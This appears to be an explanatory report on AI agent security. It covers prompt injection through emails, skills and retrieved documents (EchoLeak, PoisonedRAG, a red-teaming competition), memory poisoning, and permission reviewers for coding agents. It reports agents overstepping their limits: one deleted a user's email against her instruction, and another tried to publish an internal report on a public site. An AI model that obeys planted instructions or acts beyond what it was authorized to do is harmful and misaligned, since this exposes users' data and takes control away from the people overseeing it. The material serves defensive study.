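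A skill's inclusion in the mirror shows that it passed the organization's review, so the mirror is only as reliable as that review. Its administrators also have to keep up with security fixes and remove versions that turn out to be harmful. Because agents connect to the mirror, it also needs protection from them. This issue comes up again in the discussion of the package service in OpenAI's 2026 incident.

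### Asking again when a tool changes

When a user approves a tool, the harness can store a hash of the tool's description and check the description against it each time the agent reconnects to the server. If the description has changed, the harness disables the tool and shows the user the old and new text. This stops an operator from quietly adding instructions for the model after approval.

It leaves the server's code unchecked. An operator can keep the description "Searches the company calendar" and change the program to also copy every entry. Similar problems existed before language-model agents. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, which found that developers could change the service behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. Users of a remote server have to trust its operator or limit what the agent sends there. Frequent harmless edits also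 add to the approval requests that users may already be ignoring.

### A separate sandbox for each tool

Isolation can limit the damage when a malicious tool has passed all these checks. Pirch and colleagues recommend that each skill or tool run with its own restricted view of the files, its own network limits and only the credentials the user has granted. They also recommend fixing the list of tools in advance, so that a skill cannot substitute its own program for one the agent trusts.

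Researchers tested four OpenClaw-type agents, and OpenClaw itself failed all 16 tests. In one test, a malicious skill tried to read another skill's private log. The attack succeeded in OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and the test did not apply to the fourth agent, IronClaw. NemoClaw runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, which blocked the researchers' attempts to collect credentials and alter the agent's configuration but does not separate the skills inside it from one another.

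IronClaw goes further and runs tools in a restricted environment where they can access only the workspace and web addresses on a permitted list. The restriction does not cover tools that the agent reaches through an MCP server. A tool that can start an unrestricted shell can also bypass its own limits.

Separate sandboxes also offer little protection against malicious instructions in a skill. The instructions enter the context window, which all the tools share, so a skill with no network access can include an instruction to send the data with the agent's email tool. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the harness block tool calls while the model reads an untrusted skill's instructions. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each skill a fresh context with only the information it needs.

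A sandbox around the agent also cannot protect users from their own actions. Some ClawHavoc setup instructions included a command for the user to paste into a terminal. Anyone who did so ran the malware outside the agent's sandbox, with their own full access to the computer.

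## Retrieved data and context: a Copilot flaw and a lost instruction

In 2025 researchers found that an email from a stranger could make Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, disclose an employee's private data without any malicious software. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta researcher's email after her instruction to wait had dropped out of its context.

### How retrieval works

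A company's documents do not fit in a context window, so an assistant has to search for the few passages that are relevant to a question. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

1. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The index stores the vectors and the text.
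2. When a user asks something, the same model turns the question into a vector *q*. The software compares it with each passage's vector *d*, often by cosine similarity, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|). The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. The software picks the passages with the highest scores, perhaps the top five.
4. The harness inserts those passages into the context window next to the question, and the model writes its answer.

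If each vector had two numbers instead of hundreds, a question about travel expenses might be (3, 4) and the company's real travel policy (4, 3). Their similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. A stranger's email that closely repeats the question might also be (3, 4), so it would score 1 and rank above the policy. The score measures how well a text matches the question, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is true.

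Integrity can fail at each stage:

- At the source, someone can write or alter a document that the system will index. If the index includes incoming email, an attacker only needs the address.
- In the index, the stored copy can differ from the original. It may keep a passage that the owner has since corrected, or access rights that the owner has withdrawn.
- In the ranking, a planted passage can push the right one out of the top results.
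- In the context, the passage sits beside the user's instructions, and the model may confuse the two. A later summary may also leave out either of them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on an employee's emails, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams conversations, as United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security discovered that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot might then follow, collecting private data and passing it to the sender. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the employee did not have to click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

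Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes the Copilot flaw to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Ordinary file permissions offer little protection because Copilot has the employee's access rights, and the employee may read both the stranger's email and the confidential files.

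No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites a similar statement in the company's formal disclosure. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the official record reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), also lists no exploitation. However, Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders can do little to check. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly because it did not count effects beyond Copilot itself.

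Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. The work took five months, which Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman was very long. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found more problems in May. Information Security Buzz dates the final fix to the same month, and Aim published its findings on 11 June.

Microsoft (2025) described its defenses against prompt injection that July. The account does not mention EchoLeak, but it covers the company's response to a similar leak, reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which images in an answer could carry data to an outside server. Microsoft blocked that route and then looked for related ones, such as certain untrusted links. Blocking every such route would stop the theft even if the model still followed the email's instructions, but a planted email could still make Copilot's answer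 wrong.

### Poisoned document stores

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how many planted texts an attacker needs to produce a wrong answer. The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three public collections and picked a false answer to each. For each question, they added to the document store five texts written to rank highly for that question and to support the false answer.

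One of the stores held about 2.7 million genuine texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's chosen false answer to 97% of the questions. The size of the store offered almost no protection because the model received only the five highest-ranking passages for each question, and the five planted texts could make up all five. Rephrasing the question and screening for unnatural text did not reliably stop the attack.

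The attacker had to know roughly what users would ask, and the models are now several generations old. A current model might detect a contradiction between planted and genuine passages, but only if a genuine passage is also in its context.

### How often models follow injected text

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to measure how often indirect prompt injection succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers took part. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 leading models. The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (about 3%) and hijacked every model at least once.

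The competition used 41 scenarios, in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and gave the participant one place to write, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. The participant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, the participant had to make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

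In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it also stayed hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it. The researchers added this condition because users tend to see only the final reply.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. More capable models were not reliably safer. Models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success rates, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Differences between model families were larger, and Dziemian and colleagues attribute them mainly to training.

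Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

Attacks that beat the more robust models also worked well against other models. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit a weakness in how models in general follow instructions.

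Attackers had some advantages in the competition that they usually lack. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off their filters and ran most of the models without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But the rates may be too low for a skilled attacker, because they average in every failed attempt, including those of beginners. Four participants wrote all the attacks in four of the five most broadly effective families.

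Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Gray Swan had rerun the competition several times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection. Gray Swan has also started a bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, which should better reflect the protection users have.

### Controlling what enters the context

Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. Restricting what the search can return is a deterministic defense. The index can store each passage's source and permitted readers, so the search excludes forbidden passages before it ranks the rest. Customers can use sensitivity labels to control which files Copilot uses.

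To stop an attack like EchoLeak, the rule would also have to depend on where each text came from. For example, the harness could refuse to put outside email and confidential files into the same context. That would inconvenience an employee who wants to compare a supplier's email with a confidential draft contract. A looser rule would allow the combination but block outgoing messages and links afterward.

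Rules like these need provenance labels that record who supplied each passage. The harness has to keep the labels separate from the text, because an attacker can write "approved by the finance director" in an email. The harness also has to carry the labels over when it summarizes or copies a passage, so that untrusted text remains identifiable. Some systems, such as CaMeL, are designed to track the sources of data throughout a task.

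Harnesses can also mark untrusted text for the model. Microsoft's technique, Spotlighting, has three forms. One puts randomized markers around the text, which makes it hard for an attacker to fake the end of the passage. Another inserts a special character between all the words. The last encodes the whole text in a form that the model can decode but that looks unlike ordinary instructions. In each case the system instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The model still has to read the text, so it may follow an instruction there. The changes to the text can also make the model worse at its task.

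A scanner can check text for injected instructions before the model receives it. One example is Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. An agent needs this check on every tool result as well as on the user's request. Scanners miss new kinds of attack and sometimes block harmless text. Microsoft acknowledges that no one yet knows how to detect every injection with certainty.

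### Reading risky material in a separate context

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends isolating untrusted content, for example by processing it in a quarantined environment. An agent that pays invoices could do this as follows.

1. The harness gives the invoice to a second model that has no tools, no private files and no access to the main conversation.
2. The second model extracts the amount, the due date and the account number.
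3. Ordinary software checks that the amount is a number, that the date is a date and that the account number belongs to a known supplier.
4. The main agent receives only those three values.

An instruction hidden in the invoice may mislead the second model, but that model cannot send email or open files. The instruction also cannot reach the main agent, because it does not fit into a date or a number. An attacker can still introduce a wrong amount, so the company has to check the amount against the order.

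The separation is weaker if the second model returns free text. A summary of a report can repeat an injected instruction, which then enters the main context looking like the agent's own notes. Many tasks need free text, however. Running a second model also adds cost and delay.

### An instruction lost in a summary

Summaries can also remove text that an agent needs. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she asked it to check her real inbox as well and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email without her approval.

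Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation. The real inbox was so large that the harness had to shorten the conversation by compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. The test inbox was too small to fill the context window, so it could not have revealed the problem.

Yue's screenshots in Krebs on Security (2026) show that she ordered the agent by instant message to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to end the processes. By then, according to Windows Central, the agent had deleted hundreds of messages. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a conference speaker who said it had deleted Yue's entire inbox, which seems to be an exaggeration.

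Yue made this diagnosis herself and was not sure it was complete. She had removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. The lost instruction explains why the agent did not wait, but it does not fully explain why the agent deleted anything, since she had asked only for suggestions.

Afterward the agent apologized and told her it had saved a rule in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. The harness can reload such a rule in later sessions, so it may survive compaction better than a remark in a conversation. A harness can also copy important instructions back into the context after each compaction. In both cases the model may still fail to follow the instructions, and notes stored in memory can also be false.

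### Putting firm limits in enforced settings

A limit that must always hold belongs in the harness or in the service the agent uses. The harness can check a setting before every tool call, whatever the context window contains, so compaction cannot remove the limit. Jing and colleagues see the same idea in several recent agent designs, which enforce boundaries through the structure of the system rather than through prompts alone.

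OpenClaw has settings of this kind for commands on the user's computer. Its documentation lists three security levels: `deny` blocks all commands, `allowlist` permits only listed ones, and `full` permits everything. A separate setting controls whether the harness prompts the user for approval. The model can request a stricter approval check for a command, but it cannot loosen the user's setting.

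By default, OpenClaw gives a user who runs it alone `full` access and turns off approval prompts. OpenClaw calls this deliberate choice of convenience "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". It recommends sandboxing and separation from the host for users who need strong boundaries.

Stricter command settings would have helped Yue only if the agent deleted her email by running commands. If it used a separate email tool, that tool would have needed its own check. The most reliable protection would have been a login that let the agent read email but not delete it. The agent could still have suggested deletions for Yue to carry out herself.

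A stop button also has to work outside the conversation. A message telling the agent to stop is just more text for the model, and the harness may not deliver it until the current step ends. A control in the harness can end the loop and cancel pending tool calls without waiting for the model.

Settings are less flexible than instructions. A user can ask an agent to keep "anything that might matter for my taxes", but no simple permission rule can identify those emails. The harness can instead move deleted messages to a folder where the user can recover them, or require approval for every deletion.

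## Persistent memory: hidden instructions behind summary buttons

A false note in an agent's memory can load again in later sessions, like the rule Yue's agent saved after deleting her email. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant such notes in people's AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons.

### What Microsoft found

Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt, and clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. The companies put such links behind their summary buttons, with prompts telling the assistant to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts also included marketing copy for the assistant to store.

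The instructions behind a summary button arrive as the user's own message, rather than in a stranger's email as in the Copilot flaw, so marking outside content as untrusted does not help.

Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons, and the tools' promoters promise to "build presence in AI memory".

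These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request or whether any recommendation changed. Using an invented website, it shows that one click can add an entry to an assistant's memory, but it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical. The sample leaves out buttons that appeared only on websites, so the practice may be more common than the figures show.

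### Kinds of memory

Persistent memory saves users from repeating their preferences and lets an agent build on earlier work. Many products combine several kinds.

| Kind | Who writes it | When it loads |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | The model, or a second model that extracts facts from conversations | In every session, or when a fact seems relevant |
| Summaries of past sessions | A model, from whatever the session contained | At the start of a session, or when a summary seems relevant |
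| Instruction files | The user, an administrator or anyone who can change the project's files | At the start of a session, or when the agent opens a file in the folder they cover |
| Searchable logs | The harness, automatically | When a search matches the user's message |

An attacker may not need direct access to any of these, since logs and summaries can pick up text from a web page the agent has read. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a searchable log that splits conversations into 512-character pieces, stores them without checking whether each is worth keeping, and loads the eight that best match each new message.

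Claude Code has two kinds of memory: instruction files called `CLAUDE.md`, which developers write, and notes that the agent writes itself based on corrections and preferences. At the start of a session, it loads the main instruction files in full but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes, according to *Claude Code Memory*, which reproduces a table from the product's documentation.

A project's instruction file is shared along with its code, so anyone who gets a change to the file accepted can instruct every colleague's agent. If the file imports text from outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time. Anthropic describes both kinds of memory as "context, not enforced configuration", so neither is suitable for setting firm limits.

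### False records from an ordinary user

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user tries to corrupt a memory that an agent shares among all its users. The agents stored past questions with the reasoning used to answer them, and retrieved the most similar records as examples for each new question.

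One agent looked up hospital records. The attacker asked it questions that led it to store false reasoning linking one patient to another patient's data. The researchers then asked new questions about the first patient, as another user might, and counted how often the agent followed the false link. They ran similar tests on a shopping agent and an agent that answered exam questions.

On average, the agents stored 98.2% of the attempted false records and followed them in 76.8% of the later tests. Performance on unrelated hospital and shopping questions barely changed, so an operator who monitored only general accuracy would probably miss the attack.

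The attack depends on users sharing a memory. If each user had a separate store, the attacker would first have to get into the victim's account. The attack's success also depends on what else the memory contains. When the researchers increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset but stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and in the shopping tests.

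*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. With six genuine records already stored, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to about 7% and zero respectively. The genuine questions about the patient resembled the test question more closely than the planted ones did, so the agent tended to retrieve the genuine ones first.

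That protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, and the attack on GPT-4o-mini then succeeded 38% of the time. Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but a nearly empty memory seems to be the easiest target.

### False memories from documents

An attacker who plants text in a document does not need an account with the agent. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. Each instruction was meant to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. The researchers measured three steps separately.

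1. Storing: GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those about how an agent should act. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%.
2. Loading: A second model chose which memories to load in a later session. It loaded the false one for at least 90% of related requests and at most 18% of unrelated ones.
3. Use: Once loaded, the false memory affected between 42% and 89% of sessions with related requests, depending on the model and the type of memory.

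For all three steps together, the success rate on related requests was 41% to 74% for preferences and beliefs, and 3% to 66% for actions. On unrelated requests it never exceeded 5%. A user could therefore use a corrupted assistant for weeks without noticing until the relevant subject came up.

The attackers used an automated search to find effective wording. A simpler attack, a fake user review, made GPT-5.5 store the false memory less than 5% of the time. GPT-5.5 was also less vulnerable in harnesses that used the document format and memory tools of other companies' assistants.

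*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models. In one example, an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers remove the note and start a new session. When the user asks for a routine summary, the agent produces a complete one that names the wrong company.

Once an agent had stored a rule planted in outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later sessions. In more than half of the sessions, it also finished the task and showed no irregularities. These rates exclude cases in which the agent never stored the rule. The tasks explicitly asked the agents to adopt a workflow convention, which probably made storage more likely than in ordinary use. The models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current.

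Time alone offers little protection against instructions stored in memory. After four unrelated sessions, Claude Code with GPT-5 followed 60% of the rules it had stored, down from 70%. Das and colleagues planted an instruction in an email assistant's memory and waited through 100 harmless sessions. When the user then mentioned a sensitive subject such as taxes, the assistant, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, sent the private details to the attacker in 80% to 100% of tests, depending on the kind of memory.

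Some published attacks would be harder to carry out against a real product. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes an earlier experiment in which the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would prevent that.

### How a small risk accumulates

Suppose each session has an independent 1% chance of adding a bad entry, and entries never expire. The probability that memory is still clean after *n* sessions is 0.99^*n*. After 100 sessions, it is about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that memory contains at least one bad entry.

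A filter that cut the risk of a bad entry to 0.1% per session would raise the chance of a clean memory after 100 sessions to about 90%, but that chance would fall to 61% after 500 sessions. Better filtering delays the problem, but the system also needs a way to remove the bad entries that get through.

The 1% figure is only an illustration. Real sessions are not independent, and bad entries may be concentrated among people who often click summary buttons. A bad entry does no harm until the harness loads it and the model follows it.

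### Limiting what the agent stores

A harness can show the user each proposed memory entry and ask for approval. *PerMIT* (2026), a memory design with machine-checked integrity proofs, includes a confirmation interface. Approval would help against hidden instructions in summary buttons, because a user who wanted only a summary could notice the extra request to save something. But an agent that stores many small details would interrupt the user constantly, and the user may approve a planted rule because it looks like a sensible convention.

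A model can screen the entries instead. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag risky queries. On one hospital dataset it caught 123 of 135 malicious queries, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. Sunil and colleagues gave each proposed entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, their filter rejected every entry, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them malicious, and gave all of them a perfect score.

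Stronger instructions to the model can help too, but attackers can adapt to them. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, one set of instructions cut Kimi K2.6's rate of storing false preferences and beliefs to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the attackers tailored their text to those instructions.

Fixed rules are more predictable. Das and colleagues tested four on their email assistant and measured how well it still performed seven kinds of ordinary task. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable log.

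| Rule | Successful attacks | Average task success | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | The assistant forgets most of its own earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing more in a session once the assistant has read email | 5% | 71% | The assistant forgets what it learned from email |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Longer entries lose their meaning |
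| Label entries by source, and block sending in any session that has used untrusted material | 0% | 71% | The assistant cannot reply to email it has just read |

Results varied with the order of the sessions, so the difference between 0% and 5% may not mean much. The averages also hide complete failures. A user who mainly wants an assistant to answer email would find the last rule unacceptable, but someone who never sends anything through the assistant would lose little.

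Storing only the user's messages in memory would not block the instructions hidden in summary buttons, because they arrive as part of a user message. The harness would have to detect that the prompt came from a link.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a general conflict between usefulness and security. Storing and retrieving more material helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

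### Recording where each entry came from

The last rule in the table keeps source labels from one session to the next. Any entry the assistant writes after reading email is labeled "untrusted", and any later session that loads the entry becomes untrusted too. Das and colleagues prove that their two-session attack cannot succeed under this rule, provided the labels stay attached to the content wherever it goes. The rule does not prevent bad advice, because the assistant can still repeat a planted claim to its user.

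Labels may also show which entries need the most scrutiny. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that false entries from tools or other agents corrupted answers more often than those from users.

A more detailed record can let the agent check an entry before using it. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores facts about a project with citations to the supporting code. GitHub says that when a fact seems relevant, the assistant checks its citations against the current code. To test this, GitHub planted false facts with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reported in an engineering post, republished by enggist, that the agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories.

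These were relatively easy cases, because the code contradicted every planted fact. The assistant cannot check a supposed user preference against code, and an attacker who could change the code might make it support the planted fact. The checks also take time and use some of the context window.

### Separate stores and expiry

Giving each project its own memory store prevents a bad entry in one project from affecting the others. If the 100 sessions in the illustration are divided equally among ten projects, the chance that all ten stores are clean is still 37%, but each store has a 90% chance of being clean.

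With separate memory stores, users have to teach the agent the same preferences again in each new project, and colleagues cannot benefit from one another's corrections. Giving each user a separate store would stop the basic form of MINJA, but not an attack through a hostile document that the victim's own agent reads.

Expiry limits how long a bad entry lasts. Copilot's memories expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026). With one session a day and the same 1% risk, only the last 28 sessions matter, so the chance that memory is clean at any given moment is 0.99^28, or about 75%. Expiry would also remove correct facts, which the agent would have to learn again. Dong and colleagues add that expiry is little help if the attacker plants a record just before the victim uses the agent.

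### Finding and removing bad entries

If the harness saves a snapshot of the memory every night, the user can return to a clean version. Suppose an agent stores a bad entry on June 1 and its user notices on June 20. Restoring the May 31 snapshot removes the entry, but also everything useful the agent has learned since. Records of where each entry came from could let the user delete only the bad entry and anything derived from it.

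Selective deletion is harder when the memory system merges entries. Mem0, one system that Das and colleagues tested, compares new facts with old ones and resolves contradictions, so a false fact could replace a true one. Jing and colleagues note that rollback also becomes much harder when several agents share a memory. Restoring the memory does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as making a payment or sending an email.

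Someone has to notice a bad entry before deleting it. Microsoft lets Copilot users view and delete saved memories, and advises them to check for any they do not remember creating. Checking takes only time, but users have to know that the memory feature exists. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced that individual subscribers would get memory without opting in, although they can turn it off.

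Inspection works best for short lists of facts. A searchable log may contain thousands of fragments, and Das and colleagues warn that such stores can leave users with nothing they can inspect. Claude Code has a command that audits instruction files for outdated or conflicting content, but it could miss a planted rule that is current and doesn't conflict with other instructions.

Microsoft also provides searches that security teams can use to find links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". The results can identify employees who may have clicked a summary button, but someone still has to check what the assistant has stored in memory for each of them. A company that puts hidden instructions in its buttons can avoid detection by using different words.

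## Approving actions: human prompts and automatic reviewers

A sandbox's file and network limits cannot decide every action an agent may take. A coding agent may try to install a package from a new website or push its work to a shared repository, and whether it should depends on what the user wants. The harness can ask a person, apply a rule the user saved earlier, or ask a second model, called an automatic reviewer. Claude Code and Codex offer all three. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code.

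### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful users might also approve most prompts, because most requests are for harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, although they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

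Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with OpenAI's Codex, where users switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they do not understand.

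### Saved rules

Users can save a rule to avoid answering the same prompt repeatedly. In Claude Code, a rule can allow a tool or a type of command, deny it, or require a prompt every time. Deny rules apply even when the user has bypassed the other checks. The `dontAsk` mode, for unattended scripts, blocks almost anything that would otherwise need a prompt.

Rules are fast and predictable, but they cannot depend on why the agent wants to run a command. They can also permit far more than the user intended. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were about as broad as the Python example. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority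 of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed all Python commands. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without restrictions.

Some systems, such as CaMeL, avoid case-by-case judgment by fixing their rules before the agent reads untrusted data.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic calls its automatic reviewer auto mode. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, auto mode handles each tool call as follows.

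1. Claude Code applies the user's saved rules and a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. Auto mode ignores saved rules that would allow arbitrary code, including the Python rule above, because otherwise the most powerful commands would skip the review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder run without review. This saves time, and the user can inspect the edits later through version control.
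3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.
4. The reviewer first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this fast filter.
5. If the filter flags an action, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
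6. If the reviewer allows the action, the harness carries it out. Otherwise the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach, not a way around the block.

Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If there is no user interface, it ends the process.

The reviewer's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging and running code from unfamiliar repositories. They also require the reviewer to interpret the user's permission narrowly. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them. By August Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending code or secrets to outsiders.

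In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions.

### What the reviewer does not receive

Claude Code gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the tool results. In its prose, the agent might mislead the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. The tool results might contain injected instructions.

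Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent try to send the project's passwords to an unfamiliar website. The reviewer receives only the command and has enough reason to block it, because the user did not request it.

This design can leave the reviewer without facts it needs. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried including the prose and the results, but the reviewer then did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

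Since then Anthropic has given the reviewer more information about the agent's surroundings. For example, Claude Code now checks whether a repository is public before the agent pushes code to it, and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

A separate scanner checks tool results for injected instructions before the results reach the agent, and adds a warning to suspicious results. An injection succeeds only if it misleads the agent despite any warning and the reviewer accepts the resulting action.

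When an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, the second agent receives the instructions as if a user had written them, so a later review would treat them as authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the instructions before the second agent starts. It also reviews the second agent's actions before returning its results, in case a prompt injection misled it during the task.

### Auto-review in Codex

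OpenAI released a similar feature, auto-review, in April 2026. It reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, most of which are requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the feature changes who reviews a request but not the sandbox's limits.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions, except reading files and editing them in the project folder | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval |
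| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and some facts about the project | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its tool calls and their results |
| When it stops the agent | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews within a turn |

The Codex reviewer receives tool results, so it can check where a job's name came from. This also exposes it to any text an attacker has planted in those results. The reviewer can also read files itself, though it rarely does.

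If the reviewer denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the approval workload with 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720. An automatic reviewer handled them instead and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

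On test cases that OpenAI constructed, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attempts to use prompt injection to run an attacker's code or send data out. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review is not a defense against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

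### Anthropic's March tests

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before releasing it: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
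|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

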